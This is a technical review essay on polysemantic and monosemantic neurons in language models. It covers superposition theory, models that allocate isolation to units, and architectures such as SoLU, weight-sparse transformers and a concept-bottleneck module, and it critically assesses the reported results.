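The method was tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that did not. In 46 to 71 per cent of cases, the neuron responded significantly more to the fitting texts. The better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders reached 34 to 49 per cent. The random baseline passed in 17 to 25 per cent of cases, well above the 5 per cent expected by chance at the chosen significance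 level. Passing this test is therefore only moderate evidence for a description.

Removing a channel from the input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on other texts. The drop is partly a result of the design, because the researchers assigned each text to the channel it aligned with most, so removing that channel removes the largest contribution to the activation. The small effect on other texts is more informative, since it suggests that the channels are separate. The researchers also had the model decode the neuron's output weights. Removing a channel from these weights made its tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 per cent more frequent on average.

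The combined descriptions were most useful for moderate activations. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had responded to a text. For texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, it chose the ROTATE description in 63 to 69 per cent of cases over one based on the strongest activations. On the very strongest activations, ROTATE nearly tied with a method that combines top passages with the tokens a neuron's weights favour. This fits the JavaScript neurons, one of which was broader than its strongest responses suggested.

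The ROTATE experiments don't measure how polysemanticity changes with size, though the method could help to do so. They cover one model from each of two families, and the method always runs 50 searches, so the number of channels isn't an estimate of how many features a neuron has. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked kurtosis as OLMo-2-7B trained on 4 trillion tokens. The median started near zero, rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, with the highest values in the middle and final layers. Universal neurons in GPT-2 show a similar early rise and later plateau, although kurtosis here measures how concentrated the output weights are.

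Other recent work looks for groups of neurons instead of dividing single ones. Avrahamy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shafran, Geiger and Geva that found combinations of neurons corresponding to concepts. The study used these combinations to steer a model more effectively than with features from sparse autoencoders. Single neurons and groups both matter for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, for example, relied on a few dozen neurons. Ablating a polysemantic neuron in such a circuit also removes its unrelated functions. Avrahamy and colleagues propose tracing circuits more finely with vocabulary channels, which would let researchers remove only the part of a neuron that the task uses.

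## Theory of which features get a neuron of their own

Larger models have a greater number of selective neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. To account for this, a theory has to explain why any feature would align with a single neuron, and which features do so when a model has more features than neurons.

### Why the axes of a layer matter

The units of a purely linear layer can be rotated as freely as the axes of the residual stream. If the layer computes $h=Wx$ and the network rebuilds its input as $W^{\top}h$, multiplying $W$ by any rotation matrix $O$ changes nothing:

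$$(OW)^{\top}(OW)=W^{\top}O^{\top}OW=W^{\top}W$$

A network with a perfect sentiment unit would therefore have the same loss as a rotated copy with sentiment spread over hundreds of units.

A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$, with values between 0 and 1, each have their own unit, ReLU passes both through unchanged. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the units hold $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. The input (0, 1) gives 0.71 and −0.71, which ReLU turns into 0.71 and 0. But the input (0.5, 0.5) also gives 0.71 and 0, so later layers can't tell the two inputs apart.

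The gates of an LSTM have a similar effect. Suppose a network stores sentiment in the sum of two cells and grammatical number in their difference. At the end of a clause it should keep the sentiment and clear the number, which means setting both cells to their average. The forget gates can't do this, because they only rescale each cell separately. The network could write a correction into the cells, but it would have to compute the correction from the hidden state, through two more nonlinear functions. If each feature has its own cell, gate values of 1 and 0 are enough. The argument is weaker for features that the network always keeps and clears together, because equal gate values work just as well when the features are spread across cells.

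Special axes encourage features to align with units but don't guarantee it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes superposition as a force against this alignment.

### When two features should share a unit

Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy network that the experiments on dataset size later used, which compresses artificial features into a few hidden units and restores them with ReLU. The loss is the squared error on each feature $i$, multiplied by an importance $I_i$. Without the ReLU, it behaves roughly like

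$$L\sim\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights from feature $i$ to the hidden units. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the error that arises when one feature's activation changes the estimate of another. A linear network never gains by representing more features than it has units.

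ReLU makes some interference harmless. If $W_j\cdot W_i$ is negative, an active feature $i$ pushes the estimate of an inactive feature $j$ below zero, and ReLU resets it to zero. Interference is damaging when $W_j\cdot W_i$ is positive, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this case to false activations that corrupt the restored features.

The smallest case has two features and one unit. Each feature is active with probability $p$ and then has a random value between 0 and 1; otherwise it is zero. Let the importances be 1 and $I$, with $I$ at most 1. The network can give the unit to the first feature and always guess the average for the second, or it can store both with weights 1 and −1. With these weights and no bias for the shared unit, the losses are

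$$L_{\text{one}}=I\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right),\qquad L_{\text{both}}=\frac{p^2}{6}(1+I)$$

Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, whereas dropping a feature costs something whenever it is active. Sharing therefore wins if the features are rare enough:

$$p<\frac{2I}{1+2.5\,I}$$

Two equally important features should share the unit if each is active less than 57 per cent of the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 16 per cent. If each is active 1 per cent of the time ($p=0.01$), the second is worth storing even if it is only a two-hundredth as important.

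A polysemantic unit can also form when features are common, a possibility this comparison leaves out. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. When both features are common and important, the best solution can give them equal weights of the same sign, so the network can't distinguish which one is active.

To see what happens to individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with five neurons on ten features of decreasing importance.

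| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Features on the other neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20 to 50% | 3 | 3 features on 2 neurons |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features on 3 neurons |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features on 4 neurons |
| 5 to 8% | 0 | 8 features on 5 neurons |
| 4% or less | 0 | each feature on a pair of neurons |

As features become rarer, the network stores more of them, and fewer have a neuron of their own. The table shows the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so a typical run may look different. The hidden ReLU also doesn't help with this task, and the trained networks bypassed it where possible.

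Elhage and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a task that needs a nonlinear function, computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Again the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer, and the most important features tended to have neurons of their own. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic when only its strongest activations are checked, which may be why researchers who looked at top passages were wrong about the unmatched JavaScript neuron.

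Which features share a dimension also depends on how often they occur together. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension, while those that did tended to get separate ones.

### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the same trade-off as the division of a budget. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

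$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Two features that share a unit with weights 1 and −1 have a capacity of 1/2 each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if, at a capacity of 1, more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than it would for the sharing features. It gets nothing if even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less. Rare features have diminishing returns, meaning that the first half of a dimension lowers the loss more than the second half, so the best solution can divide dimensions between them. Common features have increasing returns, so it is better to represent some fully and drop the rest.

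Scherlis and colleagues worked out the thresholds for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. Let $v_i$ be a feature's importance, $k$ the kurtosis of the features (3 for a normal distribution, and higher for rarer features) and $\lambda$ a constant set by the total budget. For $k$ above 3, a feature gets

$$\text{a full dimension if } v_i>\lambda,\qquad\text{no capacity if } v_i<\frac{2\lambda}{k-1}$$

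and part of a dimension in between. If an active feature is equally likely to take any value between two limits of opposite sign, then $k=1.8/p$. For features active 10 per cent of the time, $k$ is 18 and the most important shared feature can be 8.5 times as important as the least important one. At 1 per cent, the ratio is about 90. Above 60 per cent, no features share.

The importance a feature needs to avoid sharing a dimension depends on the network. According to the formulas, in a network with six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the other five always gets a full dimension, however rare the features are. When Scherlis and colleagues ran the same comparison on Elhage and colleagues' network, some features remained in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others.

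A feature with a full dimension to itself (a capacity of 1) may still be spread across every unit in the layer, because capacity stays the same when all the weight vectors rotate together. Scherlis and colleagues mention such rotations as another cause of polysemantic neurons but don't study them.

### Allocating isolation to single units

Dravid and colleagues model single units directly. For each feature $r$, they take the unit that represents it most cleanly and divide that unit's variance due to the feature by its variance due to everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. The result is an isolation score $s_r$. At a score of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the unit's variance, and at any score above 1 it accounts for more than half. Two features can't both account for more than half of the same unit's variance, so features with scores above 1 all have different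 units.

The model ranks features by importance, with $r=1$ the most important, and assumes that importance falls as a power of rank:

$$w_r=Cr^{-\beta},\qquad\beta>1$$

It also assumes that a network with $N$ units has more than $N$ features at every size. The best allocation of isolation then solves

$$\max_{s_r\geq0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_r s_r\leq\kappa N$$

The logarithm comes from treating a unit as a noisy measurement of the feature. If signal and noise are both normally distributed, reading the unit leaves a fraction $1/(1+s_r)$ of the feature's variance uncertain. This fraction is a half at a score of 1, a quarter at 3 and an eighth at 7. The budget comes from assuming that the layer's total variance grows no faster than $N$, while the noise in a unit stays fixed. The constant $\kappa$ is the ratio between the two.

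To solve the problem, one sets the marginal gain equal for every feature with a positive score. This gives $w_r/(1+s_r)=\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the marginal gain. If $r_0$ is the rank at which the score reaches zero, then $\lambda=Cr_0^{-\beta}$ and

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for }r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{for }r\geq r_0$$

Treating rank as continuous and adding up the scores from rank 1 to the cutoff gives the budget:

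$$\kappa N=\frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1$$

For $\beta=2$, the right-hand side is $(r_0-1)^2$, so $r_0=1+\sqrt{\kappa N}$. The cutoff $r_0$ is 11 when $\kappa N=100$ and 101 when $\kappa N=10{,}000$.

Dravid and colleagues assume that two models share a recognisable neuron for a feature if the feature's score is at least a threshold $\tau$. Features meet this threshold up to rank $r_\tau=r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$. With $\tau=3$ and $\beta=2$, this rank is half the cutoff $r_0$, or 5.5 for the smaller budget and 50.5 for the larger. About 5 and 50 features pass, respectively, so a budget 100 times larger gives roughly ten times as many selective neurons.

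The continuous approximation is rough at the top of the list. With whole-number ranks, the cutoffs are about 8.4 and 78.6, so 4 and 39 features pass, respectively. The growth is similar. The next table uses these more exact solutions.

| Rank of feature | Isolation, budget 100 | Isolation, budget 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | about 6,170 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 385 |
| 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

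The feature at rank 4 barely passes in the small network but dominates its unit in the large one. The feature at rank 20 gains a unit of its own, while the one at rank 200 remains in superposition. If $\kappa=1$, each budget equals the number of units, and the average score of the features that pass rises from 24 to 255. The isolation left for all other features, per remaining unit, falls from 0.035 to 0.004. The model thus accounts for both cleaner selective neurons and a growing polysemantic remainder.

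### From the measured exponents to β

For large $N$, the number of selective neurons in the model grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore correspond to $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4.

This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has measured $\beta$ independently. Any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some $\beta$ above 1, so the growth in the number of shared neurons can't by itself refute the theory. Elhage and colleagues list estimating the importance curve of real models as an open problem.

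The predicted split between clean and mixed neurons is a better test, because it needs no further adjustable constant. If the number of selective neurons grows as $N^{\alpha}$, their average isolation should grow as $N^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.6$, ten times as many units should make average isolation about 2.5 times as high. Dravid and colleagues confirmed the direction of the change, but they measured the kurtosis of output weights rather than the isolation score, so they did not test the rate.

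They also ran a simulation with 1,024 to about 131,000 artificial neurons and six values of $\beta$. It reproduced the expected exponents to within about 0.05. Because they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons, the simulation supports their method of counting matches but does not test whether training produces such scores.

### Sentiment in reviews and in mixed text

Dravid and colleagues' model suggests why the choice of corpus might matter for sentiment, although they don't apply it to this case. In product reviews, sentiment helps predict much of the text and should rank near the top. In a mixture of code, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles, it would help with a much smaller share of predictions and probably rank lower.

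For $\beta=2$ and $\tau=3$, a feature at rank $r$ needs a budget of $(2r-1)^2$ to pass the threshold, which is 25 at rank 3 and 3,481 at rank 30. These ranks are illustrative, since sentiment's true rank in any corpus is unknown. When ranks are large and $\beta$ takes the values implied by the measured exponents, multiplying a feature's rank by ten multiplies the number of units it needs by 27 to 100. A network wide enough to have a sentiment unit when trained on reviews might therefore lack one when trained on mixed text.

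The account of Elhage and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Most reviews express an opinion, so sentiment is both common and important in review text, and both properties make a feature more likely to get its own dimension. Sentiment is rarer in mixed text, which makes it more likely to share dimensions with other features.

One could test this by training networks of several widths on corpora that contain the same number of reviews but different amounts of other text. If the theory is right, a network should need to be wider to develop a good sentiment unit when reviews make up a smaller part of the corpus. Every run would need the same number of updates, or at least enough that more training made no difference.

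The theory also fits the 2017 network less well in its treatment of duplicate features. In the allocation model, the loss depends only on the cleanest unit for each feature, so a second copy would use up isolation without lowering the loss. But with the sentiment unit removed, a probe on the network's other 4,095 units could still predict sentiment almost as well.

### Assumptions behind the power law

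The number of selective neurons grows slowly only because a few units can take up most of the layer's variance. In the example with a budget of 10,000, the top feature alone takes up 62 per cent of the budget. This is possible because the model limits only the layer's total variance. If each unit had its own limit, no score could exceed some maximum, and the unused budget would go to lower-ranked features. As long as that maximum was above $\tau$, the number of selective neurons would eventually grow in proportion to $N$ and their share would stay constant. Measuring how unevenly real models distribute variance over their units would therefore test a central part of the theory.

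It is also unclear why training would reward a network for making a feature readable from one unit. The next layer receives weighted sums of all the units, so it can read a feature from a combination of them, much as a probe does. The nonlinear functions give the network some reason to isolate a feature in one unit, but they don't imply the logarithmic formula.

Features without their own units may still lower a model's loss substantially. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that superposition can make the loss fall quickly, as a power of model size, for many kinds of data. They suggest that this may help explain the scaling laws of language models. If they are right, a larger model can improve substantially by representing more features in superposition. The allocation model assigns no value to features without their own units, because $\log(1+0)=0$.

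Another assumption is that independently trained models mix the lower-ranked features in unrelated ways, so polysemantic neurons rarely match. Elhage and colleagues found that which features share a neuron depends strongly on how often they occur together. Features would co-occur in similar patterns in similar text, so models trained on such text could form some of the same mixtures. Matching neurons may therefore include polysemantic ones.

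The allocation model also describes only the best final arrangement. It has no term for corpus size, although the toy experiments on memorisation suggest that a feature must occur often enough before a network represents it. It has no term for sequence length either, so it can't distinguish a feature that matters for one token from one that an LSTM must remember for 200 bytes. It doesn't explain how training would reach the best arrangement. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features jumped between different fractions of a dimension during training, and some runs ended in worse arrangements than others. Dravid and colleagues leave the derivation from training dynamics to future work.

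### Objections to the superposition account

In toy experiments, researchers choose the features, so they can show that superposition occurs. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so its polysemantic neurons may have causes other than superposition, including a simple rotation of the features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) distinguishes neurons that encode several features from superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it could without loss. In the study, dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the number of features the networks represented, sharply in narrow networks but less in larger ones. A wide network could preserve its features under dropout if each were spread over several units, which would make the neurons polysemantic even if the network had enough room for every feature.

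Elhage and colleagues prefer to define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The definition makes it partly true by construction that features get their own neurons in large enough models, so testing that claim requires a list of features chosen in some other way, such as the labelled properties used in probing.

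Elhage and colleagues also leave open whether superposition would disappear in a large enough model. Dravid and colleagues assume it would not, since their model always has more features than units. If the number of useful features were fixed, the number of selective neurons would have to stop growing once each feature had its own neuron.

The evidence for superposition in real networks is mostly indirect. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, and suggest that they distinguish rare uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German. But many early-layer neurons in OPT detect particular tokens, which can also be rare. Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine which features share a neuron, and a convincing test would need to measure separately how often each feature occurs and how much it lowers the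 loss.

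## Models designed to have more selective units

Changing a single function in the MLP raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from about 35 to 60 per cent in transformers of up to 40 layers. Size and training text therefore don't alone determine how selective a model's units are. But most of the gain disappeared at 64 layers, and the change seems to have hidden some features without removing them.

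### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, obtained this result by replacing $\phi$, the nonlinear function in each MLP. The usual choices for $\phi$ act on each unit alone. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the units of a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a layer of four units, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 0, 2, 0) becomes about (0.88, 0, 0.88, 0). A feature with its own unit keeps nearly all its strength, but one spread over two units loses more than half. This creates a training incentive to align features with units.

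Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the drop was greater in larger models. The researchers then followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters matched ordinary ones to within about 0.01 nats of loss in most cases.

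To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted the neuron as interpretable if they could find, within a minute or two, a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model at five sizes. At 64 layers, they found 42 per cent of the neurons interpretable in the model with SoLU and 33 per cent in the model without it, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

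The share stayed near a third in the ordinary models from 1 layer to 64, whereas the share of Rosetta Neurons falls as models grow. The rating method may explain the difference, because a polysemantic neuron can look selective in its strongest activations. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure for this reason.

Their evidence for hidden features starts with the recovery in performance. LayerNorm rescales whatever SoLU has shrunk. In the example above, the largest value for the single-unit feature is 4.3 times that for the spread-out feature before LayerNorm, but only 1.7 times afterwards. The denominator in SoLU also cancels out:

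$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))=\text{LN}(x\odot e^{x})$$

Dividing by the sum therefore makes the activations look cleaner before LayerNorm but has no effect on later layers. The exponential still favours large values, so the activation function as a whole changes more than how the activations look.

One researcher also sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew the hypothesis, although the researchers had the same impression of other neurons. They conclude that many features remain spread over several units, and that these features matter to the model's loss and are arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model.

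The gain in readable neurons still helped the researchers study the early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. There they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so part of the gain did not depend on SoLU.

### Transformers with few connections

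Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead of the activations. After each update, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, tightening the limit during the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the spread of a concept over many units.

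They trained the models, most of which had eight layers, on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its mean. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in this circuit, averaged over tasks. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss on the training distribution.

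With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of *nonzero* weights fixed made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. Each unit then had fewer connections, and there were more possible ways to arrange them. In the LSTM studies, wider layers always came with many more nonzero weights, so those studies couldn't have found this effect.

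Training the sparse models on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. In Pythia, by contrast, the number of neurons needed for subject-verb agreement generally fell after the model had learned the task. These results may not conflict, because the Pythia result compares checkpoints of the same run, while the other compares sparse models trained on different amounts of text.

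The circuit for closing strings contains two selective MLP neurons. One responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has nine connections. Some of its units respond to other things elsewhere in the training text, so a unit can have a clear role in a small circuit without being monosemantic.

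Circuit size is only one measure of interpretability. Gao and colleagues also tested whether circuits still worked when each unit could take only two values, like a simple on-off detector. Allowing more nonzero weights generally improved performance on this test, although it made circuits larger. The results were noisy, but they suggest that making circuits compact and making units simple detectors are partly different goals.

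*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models are much less efficient than SoLU models, needing 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current processors handle scattered nonzero weights badly. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They therefore showed the improvement with width only in models far smaller than current language models.

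### Discouraging monosemantic neurons

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposed that selective neurons may hold models back, after finding that switching off a neuron for French did less harm in larger Pythia models. A smaller share of selective neurons in larger, better-performing models would fit this proposal, but it could equally be a by-product of growth, and the number of selective neurons appears to rise as models grow.

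To find monosemantic neurons during training, they scored each activation $z$ by its squared distance from the neuron's mean $\bar z$, divided by its variance $S^2$:

$$\text{score}(z)=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

Like kurtosis, this score depends on how rare a strong value is, not on how many features cause it. If a neuron takes one fixed value on a fraction $p$ of inputs and is zero on the rest, its score when active is $(1-p)/p$, which is 99 when $p$ is 1 per cent.

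Shifting such a neuron's value to the mean before passing it on, in order to suppress it, causes the weight update to push the underlying value even further from the mean. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the neuron's gradient so that the same update moves the value towards the mean.

The researchers applied the method while fine-tuning existing models, usually to one neuron per batch. The gains were small and didn't grow with model size. BERT's average score on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, with more than three quarters of the gain coming from two of the nine results. Image models with 28 and 50 million parameters gained 0.2 points, and one with 88 million gained nothing until the researchers tuned the settings.

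Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, applied the idea to pre-training. They trained three sizes of Pythia for a tenth of the usual number of steps and added a penalty on the highest-scoring 2 per cent of activations in two middle layers. They compared the penalty with dropout. The table shows the change in average accuracy on three question-answering tests, as a percentage of the ordinary model's accuracy.

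| Parameters | Penalty, no examples in the prompt | Dropout, no examples | Penalty, five examples | Dropout, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | +2.3 | −0.4 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| 410 million | +1.7 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| 2.8 billion | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 |

The penalty usually did better than dropout, but its advantage with five examples shrank as the models grew. On one of the three tests, ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers, so gains there mean little.

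A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to the output of whole transformer blocks. The layer sizes they report equal the width of the residual stream times the number of token positions. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a penalty on its coordinates doesn't test whether selective MLP neurons are harmful.

The same study sampled 1,000 random neurons from each model and scored each neuron on its strongest feature. The average score fell as model size increased from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is consistent with a smaller share of neurons being selective in larger models.

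### Encouraging them

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, recommended the opposite. They first questioned the trend with model size, using a measure based on each neuron's input weights and bias. By this measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The GPT-2 family showed no consistent trend either.

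Yan and colleagues then looked at how individual models changed during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In three sizes of GPT-2, this training raised the weight-based measure in the earlier layers. Llama models have no bias terms, so for Llama-2-7B they measured how much activations differed between inputs, as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and this also rose. Adding a penalty on correlated activations raised it further, especially late in training, and they report that the model learned the preferences better.

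The second measure can't show whether features align with neurons, because rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the cosine similarity between two inputs. The experiment is evidence that more varied activations can help with preference training, but it doesn't show that selective neurons help.

The two recommendations therefore conflict less than they appear to. Neither group measured how a change in the selectivity of MLP neurons, confirmed by an independent test such as probing, affects the model's loss. Training otherwise identical models with a penalty on selectivity, a reward for it, or neither would test this directly.

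### A concept module at increasing scale

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gave the model its concepts in advance. The researchers, at Guide Labs, added a module between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the score $\ell_y$ for each possible output token $y$ into contributions from named concepts and a remainder:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

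Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. Because the sum is exact, its terms show how much a concept such as "Mediterranean cuisine" contributed to a word, and one can strengthen or weaken that concept directly.

The concepts come from a separate system called Atlas and are fixed before the language model is trained. Atlas extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merges them into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a short label, a one-sentence description and a list of characteristic words. The researchers then train an annotator to mark which concepts occur in each chunk of text. This annotator has labelled more than a trillion tokens, and the language model learns to predict the labels along with the text.

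Madsen and colleagues tested two kinds of model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens (a diffusion model). They trained each with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. Four measures of interpretability improved with compute in both kinds:

- how accurately the model predicts the concept labels;
- how cleanly it separates known concepts from the rest of its representation;
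- how much of its prediction passes through concepts and not the remainder;
- how closely its internal vectors for concepts match their human descriptions.

The module shifted the exponents of the compute-optimal scaling laws by a small amount that was fixed for each kind of model. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the performance penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale, but establishing this requires the loss curves as well as the shift. If the part of the loss that compute can reduce falls as $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is compute, and the module lowers $\gamma$ by $\delta$, then the ratio of this reducible loss with the module to that without it grows as $C^{\delta}$. For $\delta=0.005$, a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the ratio by about 3.5 per cent. If the exponents instead describe how to divide compute between model size and data, they don't measure the module's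 effect on loss.

The largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, about 4 per cent of them in the module. Its loss was within 0.11 nats of the value predicted from small models. That is a good forecast, but it is too imprecise to rule out a modest increase in loss from the module, since SoLU changed the loss by only about 0.01 nats. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The difference in compute makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall, if any, comes from the module.

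The 2017 network was trained without sentiment labels, so its sentiment unit is evidence that predicting text can by itself lead a network to isolate a feature. For Steerling-8B, by contrast, the researchers chose and labelled the concepts and trained the model to represent them. If a larger model predicts those labels better, it may simply be a better classifier. Steerling-8B is closer to the beer-review network that received star ratings as an input, although Steerling-8B has to infer its concepts from the text.

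A designed concept may also encode more than its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its measured contribution to the output would be correct even though its label omits gender. The module sits on top of the transformer, so the MLP neurons underneath could be as polysemantic as in any other model. One could check this by probing the MLP neurons in the paired models, with and without the module, for the same concepts at each size. This would show whether training on labelled concepts also makes individual neurons more selective.
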